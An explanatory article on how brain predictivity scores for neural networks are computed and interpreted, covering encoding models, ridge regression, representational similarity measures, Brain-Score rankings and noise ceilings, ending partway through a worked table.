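# Brain predictivity as a measure of neural network quality

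## Brain recordings, network activations and three meanings of model quality

Brain predictivity measures how well an artificial neural network can predict brain activity. Researchers show the same images, sounds or sentences to a network and to a person or a monkey, and record the network's internal numbers and the brain's responses. They then fit a mapping from the numbers to the responses and test it on stimuli that weren't used in the fitting. The accuracy on those stimuli is the network's brain predictivity. The internal numbers and the mapping together make up an encoding model.

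Neuroscientists adopted brain predictivity to find better models of the visual system. Many researchers have since taken a high score as a sign that a network represents the world as people do. Critics answer that a network can score well because its features are generic, because the test stimuli contain confounds (shape and texture, for instance, tend to vary together in photographs), or because a flexible mapping from activations to brain recordings accounts for much of the fit.

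### Activations

A neural network consists of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on their connections, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. After that, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

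The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input mainly from the one before. In a network for recognising objects, the first layer works on the pixel values of a photograph and the last gives a score to each category, such as "chair" or "face". A layer of 1,000 units in between turns each photograph into a list of 1,000 numbers, one for each unit's activity. This list is the layer's representation of the photograph. Researchers can measure it exactly, for every unit and any stimulus, which they cannot do with a brain.

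Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer holds a separate list of activations for every token, so someone comparing the model with a brain has to decide which list to use. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compared models trained on stories and on computer code, using the activations at the last token of each stimulus, after the model had processed all the preceding text.

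### Recordings from macaques and people

Most of the brain data on vision come from the ventral stream, the chain of areas that primates use to recognise objects. It runs from V1 at the back of the brain through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Neurons in V1 respond to edges. In IT, the population's activity indicates what kind of object is in view, even when its position, size and pose change a good deal. V4 is between the two in function as well as location. Macaques have areas corresponding to the human ones, which is why research on human vision relies so heavily on monkey recordings.

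Electrodes record neural activity most directly. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues used electrode arrays implanted in two macaques and selected 296 sites that responded to visual input, 168 in IT and 128 in V4. The monkeys held their gaze still while each of nearly 6,000 images appeared for 100 milliseconds. At every site, the team counted spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal one another, between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. They then averaged the counts to get one number for each site's response to each image.

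A few hundred sites are a tiny sample of the neurons in these areas, and each site can pick up several neighbouring neurons at once. The averaging discards the order of events inside the window, and the data omit anything the neurons did later. Newer datasets fix some of these problems. Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari (2026), in *BBScore*, a Stanford lecture on benchmarking software, describe one with 22,248 images and 1,024 recorded units in each animal, which researchers can divide into 10-millisecond slices, though it still comes from two macaques. Spike counts also don't capture the chemistry inside and between cells. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, expect that many applications, though not all, can do without this detail.

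Human data come mostly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which needs no surgery. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, and each scan returns one value for every voxel, a small cube of the brain. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, a widely used set of human responses to photographs, voxels measure 1.8 millimetres along each side. Each voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons. If half of them respond more strongly to faces and half to chairs, the voxel may give much the same value for a face as for a chair.

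Timing is the other weakness of fMRI, and it matters most for language. In one dataset in the Stanford lecture, people listened to podcast stories totalling 78,893 words over about 370 minutes, with a scan every two seconds, or roughly seven words per scan. A voxel has a single value for each scan, while a language model has separate activations for each of the seven words. The blood response also lags behind the words, and the software allows four seconds for the delay.

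Studies of this kind focus on the language network, a set of regions mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond when people read or hear sentences. The test data are small by the standards of machine learning. One dataset that *Language, Not Code Abstraction* used records the whole network's response to each of 1,000 sentences, averaged over five readers, giving one number per sentence. Another has fMRI from five people listening to eight stories. A third comes from electrodes on the surface of the brain in five patients, which track the response word by word, but only where the patients happened to have electrodes.

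### How the comparison became a ranking

By the early 2010s neuroscientists had good models of V1 but not of V4 or IT. Yamins and colleagues searched through thousands of convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small filters at every position in an image) and built one that recognised objects about as well as people do. They never adjusted its internal weights to fit neural data. Even so, weighted sums of its top-layer activations predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance (the variance left after allowing for a site's own noise) at the median IT site, nearly double the figure for the best earlier model. The layer just below the top was the best match for V4. The team also tested a hypothetical model that was given every object's correct category. It predicted IT much less well than the network did, so category labels alone could not account for the result.

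In the same year, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 model representations with human fMRI and monkey cell recordings. It used representational similarity analysis, which compares which pairs of images each system treats as alike, instead of fitting a mapping to individual neurons. The best match to IT was a deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Older models, including some that neuroscientists had based on the anatomy of the visual system, failed to reproduce the sharp division in IT between animate and inanimate things. The deep network fully explained IT only after the researchers added components trained to separate the main categories and reweighted its layers to fit the brain data.

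These results led researchers to look for networks that matched the brain even better, and they needed common tests to compare them. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf, a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues released a preprint, *Brain-Score*, and a public platform where anyone could submit a network and see how it ranked. Early on, some small networks looked more brain-like than many of the top performers on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

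In 2020, Schrimpf and colleagues justified the platform by arguing that vision science had split into laboratories that each explained one brain area or one task, and that a shared set of tests would push modellers towards a single account of vision. Each benchmark on the platform therefore includes data from an experiment, instructions for repeating it on a network, and a method for scoring the result. A network has to take pixels as input, consist of neuron-like parts, and attempt the same tasks as the human or animal subjects. Its makers have to state which layer corresponds to which brain area.

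At the time, the platform had six benchmarks and averaged them with equal weights because any other weighting seemed arbitrary. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) found that, despite the equal weights, behavioural scores largely determined the averaged vision ranking. A high place in that ranking is therefore weaker evidence of brain predictivity than the platform's name suggests.

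Brain-Score has since grown to cover language as well as vision, and it draws on dozens of neural and behavioural datasets, according to MIT Quest, which develops it with the Swiss university EPFL. A vision network can receive separate scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT, as well as a combined neural score, a behavioural score and an overall average. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) used this breakdown. The organisers' 2022 competition rewarded better models. The next one, which Brain-Score (2024) advertised to vision researchers, looked for the platform's weaknesses by giving prizes for benchmarks on which the leading models fail.

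### What "a better model" can mean

A network that climbs such a ranking is better at something, but researchers have had at least three different things in mind.

A model may be a better predictive tool, meaning that it forecasts brain responses more accurately. How it computes its forecasts doesn't matter for this purpose, as long as they hold for the stimuli in question. BERG, a software package for simulating brain responses, uses networks this way. Its users can run hundreds of Brain-Score vision models to predict electrode recordings that nobody has made. Schrimpf and colleagues also had medical uses in mind, such as working out which patterns of electrical stimulation would give a blind person a particular visual impression.

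The network may be a better computational model of the brain. This is a stronger claim because it means that the network carries out the same computations as the brain, which accurate predictions do not establish. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) cite Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the motions of the planets well from a false account of the heavens. They also cite networks trained on simulated orbits, which predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems. This suggests that the networks had not learned Newton's laws, even though those laws had generated all their training data.

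Researchers use "mechanistic" in different senses. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, distinguish statistical models, which only need to map inputs to the right outputs, from mechanistic models, which aim to capture the causal steps in between. They judged that deep networks were at best statistical models of human vision. Schrimpf and colleagues call any model built from artificial neurons and their connections "mechanistic", even if it is complex and nobody can explain it. A high-scoring network is already a leading hypothesis about the mechanism under this usage, but may be no more than a very good fit under the stricter one. Wichmann and Geirhos grant that an organ as complicated as the brain may have no simple model that predicts it well, so a network's opacity does not by itself rule it out as a model of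 the brain.

Or the network may be a better AI system: more accurate, more human-like in its mistakes, more robust when someone tampers with its input, or safer. Schrimpf and colleagues hoped that closeness to the brain would bring some of these benefits. The Stanford lecture lists all three kinds of reason together. It calls deep networks the best current computational theories of the ventral stream and adds that brain-aligned models often generalise better. But the final output of the basic procedure it teaches is a prediction accuracy.

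A network can be better in one of these senses without being better in another. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) tested hundreds of image networks for accuracy on ImageNet and for prediction of macaque IT responses. EVA-02, released in 2023, classified the images more accurately than the human participants, but it predicted IT responses no better than MobileNetV3, a lightweight network from 2019. EVA-02 is therefore the better choice for classifying images, but for simulating IT it has no advantage over MobileNetV3, which needs less computation. Their equal scores don't show whether either network computes as IT does, since two networks can reach the same score through different features.

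EVA-02's accuracy does not make it more human-like, either. Linsley and colleagues also had people mark the parts of each picture that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these with the parts that drove the networks' decisions. Agreement was highest for a network trained to keep its answer when someone slightly alters an image to mislead it, and fell steeply among more accurate networks.

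### An outside standard for a network's concepts

This work is also relevant to interpretability researchers, who try to establish what a network's activations represent. Serre and Pavlick mention a well-known example, the "Golden Gate Bridge feature", which is a pattern of activity in a language model tied to that landmark. Researchers usually name such a pattern by looking at the inputs that activate it, but the pattern may not match the human concept it is named after. It could also respond to any red suspension bridge or to San Francisco fog, and the model's correct answers about the bridge would not reveal this.

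The difference matters in practice because people use human concepts, such as harm and consent, to specify what AI systems should and shouldn't do. A monitor that searches a network's activations for one of these concepts can work only if the network represents a similar concept.

Researchers can check their interpretation of a network against brain data, which do not depend on that interpretation. Single-neuron recordings from the human medial temporal lobe have revealed "concept cells", which respond selectively to, for example, the Sydney Opera House or Jennifer Aniston. If a network and a brain grouped the same stimuli in the same way, including doubtful cases, that would be some evidence that the human label for the grouping fits. Predicting brain responses accurately is not enough for this purpose, because the two representations must be organised alike.

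So far the resemblance between concept cells and network features is loose, and two systems can both respond to landmarks but differ considerably in where the boundaries of that category fall. Serre and Pavlick suggest a more exact test. In a language model, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations for "good" steers the output to "bad", adding another steers it to the Spanish "bueno", and the same additions work across many contexts. If human knowledge has a similar structure, relations such as "opposite of" should appear as consistent directions in neural activity, which brain imaging or electrodes could detect.

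## How a brain predictivity score is computed

Computing a brain predictivity score takes several steps, and at nearly every step the researcher must choose among reasonable options. Two laboratories can therefore give the same network different scores from the same recordings. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), a study of 47 image and video networks, describes each of its choices explicitly, which makes the steps easy to follow.

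### From stimuli to features

The brain data in that study are fMRI recordings from ten people who watched three-second video clips. Each person saw 1,000 clips three times, for fitting the mapping, and another 102 clips ten times, for testing it. The team averaged the responses to each clip, which cancels some of the noise. This matters most in the test set because noise there lowers every network's score.

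The networks then processed the same clips. Image networks can't take video as input, so the team ran them on each frame and averaged the activations over the three seconds. They also averaged the video networks' activations over time. This gives one list of numbers per clip, to go with the one number per voxel. But averaging discards the order of the frames, so an image network produces the same average for a clip of a door opening as for that clip played backwards.

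For speech, the researcher also has to decide how to handle the delay in the blood response. The Stanford software assumes a fixed delay. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) instead copies the features at several delays, such as zero, two, four, six and eight seconds, and uses regression to find the best combination for each voxel. Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari also offer a quicker option that averages over each whole story, but this leaves only 27 data points, one for each story in their dataset.

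A single layer may contain many thousands of units, so researchers often reduce the number of features before fitting a model. Höfling and colleagues used a random projection, in which each new feature is a sum of the old ones with random weights. They reduced every layer to 5,919 features, enough to roughly preserve the distances between clips. A common alternative, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. This risks discarding information that matters for predicting the neurons if they depend on directions in which the activations vary little.

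### Fitting the weights

The next step is to predict each voxel or neuron from the features. The standard method is ridge regression, which has a compact formula:

w = (X′X + kI)⁻¹X′y

Here X is a table with one row per training stimulus and one column per feature, and y lists one voxel's responses to those stimuli. X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The result, w, holds one weight per feature. To predict the voxel's response to a new clip, the researcher multiplies each of the clip's features by its weight and adds up the products.

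The number k sets the size of the penalty on large weights. The formula gives the weights that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors plus k times the sum of the squared weights. When k is zero, the method is ordinary least squares. With 5,919 features and only 1,000 clips, infinitely many sets of weights would then reproduce the training responses exactly, and most of them would do badly on new clips. When k is very large, the weights shrink towards zero and the model predicts the voxel's average response for every clip.

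Researchers choose the penalty k by cross-validation. They set aside part of the training data, fit the weights on the rest with several values of k, and keep the value that best predicts the part they set aside. Höfling and colleagues tried 19 values between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁹. *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, which predicts responses to photographs from a language model's 768 features, tried 20 values and kept 515 photographs for the final test. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* used a separate penalty for each voxel and tried more closely spaced values where the penalty was weak.

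A feature set can also predict a brain area well on its own but contribute almost nothing once correlated features are added to the regression. Dupré la Tour and colleagues used hand-made labels for what was on screen to predict brain activity in people watching films. The labels predicted activity in the areas that respond to particular categories, but also in early visual areas, which respond to much simpler things. In films, what is on screen is often correlated with how it moves. When the team added motion features to the same regression, with a separate penalty for each feature set, the labels contributed only in the category areas.

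### Scores, layers and averages

The researcher uses the fitted model to predict the test responses, then compares the predictions with the recordings. The Stanford software uses Pearson's correlation, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. Höfling and colleagues used R², the share of the variance in the responses that the predictions account for. The two measures can differ greatly. If a neuron fires 10, 20 and 30 spikes and the model predicts 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1 but R² is about −4.7, far worse than always predicting the average. Even when the predictions have the right scale, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an R² of only 0.25. Many researchers then divide the score by a noise ceiling.

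This procedure gives a score for one layer, but a network has many. Höfling and colleagues considered up to 15 layers per network, chose the one with the highest score on the training clips, averaged over the ten people, and reported only that layer's score on the test clips. Others use the highest score from any layer as the model's overall score. Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, scoring every layer of each language model against fMRI from people inventing new uses for everyday objects. They reasoned that different layers capture different levels of abstraction, so each model should be judged by the layer that matches the brain most closely.

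The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose every layer of a network has a true score of 0.20 and the measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best of ten layers will score about 0.23 on average, and the best of fifty nearly 0.25. Real layers share the same test data, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but it still favours deeper networks. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* picks the layer with the largest absolute score separately in each scanning session and then averages over sessions, so the final figure may combine several layers rather than describe any single one. Choosing the layer on separate data, as Höfling and colleagues did, takes little extra work and avoids this inflation.

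Finally, the researcher combines the scores for thousands of voxels or a few hundred neurons into one number. Some use the mean, while Yamins and colleagues reported the median site in their 2014 study. Dropping voxels whose reliability is below a set threshold, as the Stanford software does, raises the average. Two networks can also have the same average while predicting quite different neurons well, and you can't tell them apart from the published score.

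### Comparing distances instead of predicting responses

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the same activations and recordings but needs no regression. For each pair of stimuli, the researcher calculates how different the network's two lists of activations are, and does the same for the brain's two response patterns. Höfling and colleagues' 102 test clips form 5,151 pairs, which gives 5,151 distances for the network and 5,151 for the brain. The RSA score is the correlation between these two sets of distances. It is high if the pairs of clips that differ most in the network also differ most in the brain.

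RSA works with small datasets because, in its basic form, it has no weights to fit. Ismayilzada and colleagues chose it because each of their participants had seen only about 23 objects per task, too few for a useful regression. But researchers still have to choose how to measure the distance between two patterns. Höfling and colleagues used one minus the correlation, which is common, but *Measures of Neural Similarity* argued in 2019 that neuroscientists had often just assumed this was the right measure, and tested it against others. RSA can also include fitting. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues reweighted the components of nine networks to match human IT responses to 62 object images before comparing distances.

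A related method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares tables of similarities between stimuli after subtracting the average from each feature. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that CKA can be unreliable when there are more features than stimuli. Brain studies usually have more features than stimuli.

Regression and RSA can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network, as a small example shows. One network has two units, a and b. Unit a is 1 if the picture contains a face and 0 if it doesn't, and unit b measures brightness. A second network is identical except that its first unit is ten times as active, so its features are (10a, b). If a neuron's response is 2a + 3b, regression without a penalty assigns weights of 2 and 3 to the first network's units and 0.2 and 3 to the second's. The two networks'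 predictions are then identical for every picture.

Suppose both networks are shown three pictures: a dim mug (0, 0), a dim face (1, 0) and a bright mug (0, 2). In the first network, the straight-line distance from the dim mug is 1 to the dim face and 2 to the bright mug. In the second, it is 10 to the dim face and still 2 to the bright mug, so the dim mug's nearest neighbour is now the bright mug. If the brain consists of two neurons that respond exactly as a and b do, both networks predict it perfectly, but the first has an RSA score of 1 and the second about −0.3.

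Ridge regression falls between these two. It penalises large weights, so the penalty has a greater effect on the first network, where the first unit's weight is 2, than on the second, where a much smaller weight is enough. The predictions therefore differ a little. Many researchers standardise each feature before fitting, so that all features vary by the same amount. This removes the factor of ten and makes the two networks identical again, for both RSA and ridge. In this example, a seemingly minor technical setting determines whether the networks differ at all.

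Real networks do differ in this way. According to *Representation Biases*, trained networks represent some features much more strongly than others because those features are simpler or more common in the data, even when the weaker features are just as important to the task. In an RSA comparison, the strong features dominate the distances. One can argue that they should, since a brain area in which faces and mugs are far apart differs from one in which they are close together, or that the scale of a unit is arbitrary as long as the next layer can correct for it. This is a disagreement about what similarity means, so the data can't settle it.

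Other changes to a network produce different patterns of disagreement between the measures. The table adds a third measure, one-to-one matching, which pairs each neuron with the single unit whose activity correlates best with the neuron's.

| Change to the network | Regression without a penalty | RSA with straight-line distances | One-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all units by ten | Same score | Same score | Same score |
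| Multiply one unit by ten | Same score | Can change | Same score |
| Add copies of one unit | Same score | Can change | Same score |
| Rotate the axes, so that each unit becomes a mixture of the old ones | Same score | Same score | Can change |

The choice of measure therefore determines which differences between a network and a brain count. Regression is also one-directional. As the neuroscientist Alex Williams explains in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, a network's activations may predict the brain's responses well even when the brain's responses don't predict the network's activations. A high regression score means that the network contains the information needed to reconstruct the recordings, but it may also contain a great deal that the brain area lacks. RSA gives the same score in both directions and compares how the network and the brain organise information.

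### How flexible should the mapping be?

Regression is the least strict of the three measures in the table. Kazemian (2025), in *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*, another Stanford lecture, recommends one-to-one matching for places like the retina, where individuals have much the same types of cell. Cell types in IT are less alike across individuals. Two monkeys may represent the same objects equally well with neurons that have no exact counterparts in the other animal, and the electrodes reach only a small and arbitrary sample. A measure that required a match for each neuron would rate one monkey's IT as a poor model of another's. The weighted sum used in regression allows for this variation.

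The objection to regression is that it is too flexible. Conwell, Prince and colleagues raised this possibility about the standard methods in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, after finding that many networks predicted the brain about equally well even though their representations clearly differed. Höfling and colleagues found a similar problem with video. Under regression, their best networks predicted a person's responses at least as well as other people's brain activity did in almost every area they examined, which left little room to separate the networks. They saw no such limit with RSA.

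*Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* tested how well networks predicted neurons in MT, a motion-sensitive brain area. The networks learned to compress and reconstruct their input, some in one stage and some in several. Both designs predicted the neurons about equally well, so the regression score alone would not have distinguished them. But each neuron's prediction depended on only a few of the model's variables in the multi-stage networks, and on many in the single-stage ones.

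*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) raises a similar concern about models of behaviour, warning that flexible fitting can improve a model's accuracy and still favour the wrong model. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* criticises the field more harshly, arguing that it never agreed on what makes a model good, adopted predictivity as a stand-in, and then overfitted to it.

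A weighted sum is fairly restrictive compared with other mappings researchers could use. In *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping*, Anand, Sen and Roy (2021) instead trained a small neural network to turn activations into firing rates. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the average error in predicting IT fell from 0.379 with a linear mapping to 0.265. They concluded that the nonlinear mapping was the better measure because networks are nonlinear and their layers don't correspond neatly to brain areas.

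If the aim is to judge the network, a flexible enough mapping is a problem because it can learn to predict the brain from raw pixels, with no vision model in between. The score would then reflect what the mapping had learned. Kazemian therefore recommends nonlinear mappings to engineers who only need accurate predictions, but advises against them for testing theories of the brain. Linear regression carries less of this risk because it can't create new nonlinear features, but it can still rely on only a small, useful part of a large representation. Researchers have looked for a compromise by using mappings with fewer features, or by testing how much flexibility they need to map one animal's brain onto another's.

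### When the measures disagree

Soni and colleagues argued in 2024 that the choice of measure has a profound effect on conclusions about networks and brains. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reports the correlations from that study. Across a collection of models, ridge scores correlated with RSA scores at 0.73 and with CKA scores at 0.67, and RSA correlated with CKA at 0.64. A correlation of 0.73 means that the two measures share about half their variance. They will usually agree about which models are very good and which are very bad, but they can easily disagree about which of two good models is better, which is often what people want to learn from a ranking.

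Different measures can also show different trends. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* contrasts the finding that Brain-Score results rise with ImageNet accuracy until they plateau with an RSA study in which more complex models were less like the human brain. The measure may not be the only cause, since accuracy is not the same as complexity and the studies used different data. Still, a claim that better networks are becoming more (or less) brain-like needs to hold under more than one measure.

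Some findings hold across different mapping methods. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* compared the features that many vision networks share with those peculiar to one network, and found that the shared features were more similar to the brain. The pattern was highly consistent across ridge regression, unpenalised regression and one-to-one matching, so a flexible mapping is unlikely to explain it.

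Several groups have tried to work out which measure is best, but the answer depends on the standard used to judge them. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) judged measures by how well they separate families of models, and found that stricter measures did better than looser ones. This test assumes that models should look similar within a family and different across families, which the paper acknowledges isn't always true. Acosta, Conwell and colleagues instead judged measures by how well they reflected the anatomy of the cortex across individuals. The best measures were those that compare responses directly, as regression does, rather than through distances between stimuli.

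A seemingly more neutral way to compare similarity measures is to test how well they track differences in networks' behaviour. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024), CKA did this better than linear predictivity. Yamins and Nayebi point out that many of the networks in that comparison had random weights or performed poorly. They expect ridge regression to track behaviour better than RSA or CKA among networks that are good at their task, but nobody has tested this yet.

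Yamins and Nayebi base their prediction on a mathematical argument that the choice of measure should matter much less than it seems to. The argument concerns two networks in which the activations of one can be written as weighted sums of the other's, both before and after a layer's nonlinear step. That step acts on each unit separately and bends its output at a particular point, such as where negative values become zero. If the units of one network were mixtures of the other's, the bends would fall in different places and the match would break down at the next layer. A loose, linear match at two successive stages therefore implies a strict match between individual units. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, with few exceptions, a match at the end of two networks implies a match in the earlier layers.

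The proofs require that the task be hard enough to put the units to use and that the networks be minimal, with no redundant parts. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that it is not known whether brains or large trained networks meet the second condition. Even in their theory, RSA and CKA scores can vary arbitrarily when one network has more copies of a unit than another, unless the researcher corrects for this first. They suggest that such differences may explain the imperfect correlations in Soni and colleagues' data. They also suggest that the electrodes or voxels may sample some kinds of neuron more than others, in which case the disagreement would come from the recordings and not the models.

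For now, the usual advice is to report several measures. *Mind over metrics* and *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) both recommend this because each measure captures a different aspect of similarity. Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari tell their students to start with ridge regression and add RSA if they want to know about the structure of the representation. Reporting several measures is sensible, but it leaves a network without the single score that a leaderboard needs.

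### Averaging benchmarks

Brain-Score gives neural and behavioural scores equal weight in its average, but the score that varies more across networks has more influence on the ranking. Suppose behavioural scores run from 0.1 to 0.6 and neural scores from 0.4 to 0.5. Going from the worst to the best behavioural score would raise a network's average by 0.25, while the same change in neural score would raise it by 0.05.

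This is why behaviour dominated the platform's ranking in 2024. According to *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, behavioural scores explained 95.25 per cent of the variance in the overall average, and neural predictivity explained 33.33 per cent. The figures add up to more than 100 because the two scores overlap. The two top-ranked networks were only 71st and 75th on neural scores. Across the 80 models with complete results, the average correlation between pairs of measures was just 0.198, and some pairs were negatively correlated.

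The study also tested two other ways of combining the scores. The first rescaled each measure to the same mean and spread before averaging. The resulting order correlated with the original at 0.92, and behaviour still had the most influence because a few extreme neural scores widened the spread, leaving the other networks' neural scores close together after rescaling. Rescaling also means that a network's score changes whenever someone submits a new network. The second method averaged each network's ranks. Its order correlated with the original at only 0.47, but ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores. Neither method accounts for how the measures relate to one another. The study raises the question of whether, for instance, a high score for IT should count for less if the same network predicts V1 and V2 badly, since the network may have reached its IT-like responses through different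 earlier steps from the brain's.

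## Noise ceilings

Every brain predictivity score also depends on how noisy the recordings are. A correlation of 0.5 between predicted and recorded responses may come from an excellent model of a noisy neuron or a rather poor model of a reliable one, as Schoppe et al. (2016) pointed out in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*. To separate these cases, researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach on those recordings, and divide the raw score by it. The common interpretation of a score near the ceiling, that the model has explained almost everything there is to explain, depends on how the researchers estimated the ceiling and which neurons and stimuli they included.

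### Deriving the ceiling from repeats

Suppose a monkey sees each of 100 images 20 times. Each response of a neuron is the sum of a signal, which depends only on the image, and noise, which varies independently from one presentation to the next. The researcher averages the 20 responses to each image. Let S be the variance of the signal across images, and N the variance of the noise that remains after averaging. The averaged responses have a variance of S + N. A perfect model would predict the signal exactly, but no model could predict the noise, so the largest share of variance that a model can explain is S/(S + N). This share is called the reliability, and its square root is the highest possible correlation between a model's predictions and the averaged responses.

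S and N can't be observed separately, but the repeats make it possible to estimate their ratio. The researcher splits the presentations at random into two sets of ten, averages each set, and correlates the two averages across the 100 images. Half as many presentations leave twice as much noise, so the split-half correlation, r, is S/(S + 2N). This is lower than the reliability of the full data. The Spearman-Brown correction, which two psychologists published in 1910 for use with mental tests, makes up the difference:

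reliability = 2r/(1 + r)

Substituting S/(S + 2N) for r gives S/(S + N), as required. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) presents the full derivation and recommends averaging the result over many random splits.

Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2025) explain why the square root is needed in *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*. Two sets of recordings both contain noise, but a model's predictions contain none, so a perfect model correlates better with the recordings than a second, equally noisy set of recordings would.

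If the split-half correlation is 0.50, the reliability is 1.00/1.50, or 0.667, and the ceiling is 0.816. A model with a raw correlation of 0.57 then has a normalised score of 0.57/0.816, or 0.70. Squaring this score shows that the model accounts for 49 per cent of the explainable variance. If the split-half correlation is 0.40 instead, the reliability falls to 0.571 and the ceiling to 0.756. The same raw correlation then gives a normalised score of 0.75, or 57 per cent of the explainable variance, although the model's predictions are no better.

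Schoppe and colleagues showed that researchers can avoid splitting the presentations into halves, which is slow because 20 presentations can be halved in 92,378 ways. Their method measures the noise from how much the responses to each stimulus vary between repeats, then subtracts it from the total variance.

### Correlation and variance

Researchers often mistake the reliability for the maximum correlation a model can reach. Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) warn in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* that it is a limit on explained variance, even though it comes from a correlation. The mistake makes the ceiling too low, so the model in the example above would appear to reach 86 per cent of the ceiling (0.57/0.667) instead of 70. The paper's literature review suggests that this is the most common way of reading split-half ceilings.

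*The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* (Pospisil and Bair, 2021) shows how large the error can be by comparing several corrections on simulated noisy neurons. When a model truly explained half of the variance, one split-half correction gave an average of 1.04, which would mean a perfect fit. A missing square root would have about this effect. In that simulation, the reliability was about 0.5 and the model's uncorrected squared correlation was 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.5 gives the correct value of 0.5, but without the square root the divisor becomes 0.5 squared and the result is 1.

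The opposite error is to divide a correlation by the noise ceiling and then report the result as a share of explainable variance without squaring it. *TRIBE* (2025), which predicts fMRI responses to films, calculated the ceiling correctly and reported a normalised correlation of 0.54, but described this as 54 per cent of explainable variance. The correct share is 0.54 squared, or about 29 per cent.

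### Errors in the estimate

Even with a correct formula, the noise ceiling is only an estimate. With 100 images, a split-half correlation of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.075, so values of 0.40 and 0.50 could easily come from the same neuron. The 49 and 57 per cent in the example may therefore differ only by chance.

For noisier neurons, the uncertainty can be so large that the score is useless. Pospisil and Bair fitted a simple curve to the responses of neurons in the motion area MT and calculated confidence intervals for the corrected scores. For one neuron, the curve appeared to explain 181 per cent of the explainable variance, which is impossible. For another, the estimate was a plausible 59 per cent, but the interval ran from 0 to 100.

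Scores can exceed 100 per cent without anyone having made a mistake. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, found such scores in some voxels and attributed them to random noise. If a model is perfect, an unbiased estimate of its score should exceed 100 per cent about half the time. Capping those estimates at 100 per cent pulls the average below the true value.

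The ceiling can also be biased. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) analyzed the common methods mathematically and checked the results on simulated and real recordings. For neurons or voxels that respond only weakly to the stimuli, the estimate tends to be too high when there are few stimuli. Chance sometimes makes the estimated reliability negative, and researchers replace these values with zero because a negative number has no real square root. They keep the values that are too high by chance, so the errors no longer cancel, and the inflated ceiling makes a model look worse than it is.

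The split-half estimate is too low if the signal itself changes between repeats, because the method counts such changes as noise. For example, an electrode may shift between sessions, or the brain may respond differently to a picture once it is familiar. Maier and colleagues found that this bias shrinks with more repeats, but it can matter when each image appears only two or three times. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* used three repeats per image and took the highest of three reliability estimates to offset this bias. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates risks an overestimate, as it does when researchers pick a network's best layer.

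### Noisy neurons and narrow stimulus sets

When a voxel's noise ceiling is low, a weak prediction can score close to 100 per cent of it. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) kept every voxel whose estimated ceiling was above 0.05. At that threshold, a correlation of 0.04 counts as 80 per cent of the ceiling. With 100 test stimuli, a correlation that small could easily be chance, since two unrelated sets of numbers often correlate at 0.1.

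Such voxels can even change which network wins. Suppose a benchmark has two voxels, a reliable one with a ceiling of 0.9 and a noisy one with a ceiling of 0.2:

| | Reliable voxel: raw score (normalised) | Noisy voxel: raw score (normalised) | Mean raw score | Mean normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.72 (0.8) | 0.08 (0.4) | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Network B | 0.54 (0.6) | 0.16 (0.8) | 0.35 | 0.7 |

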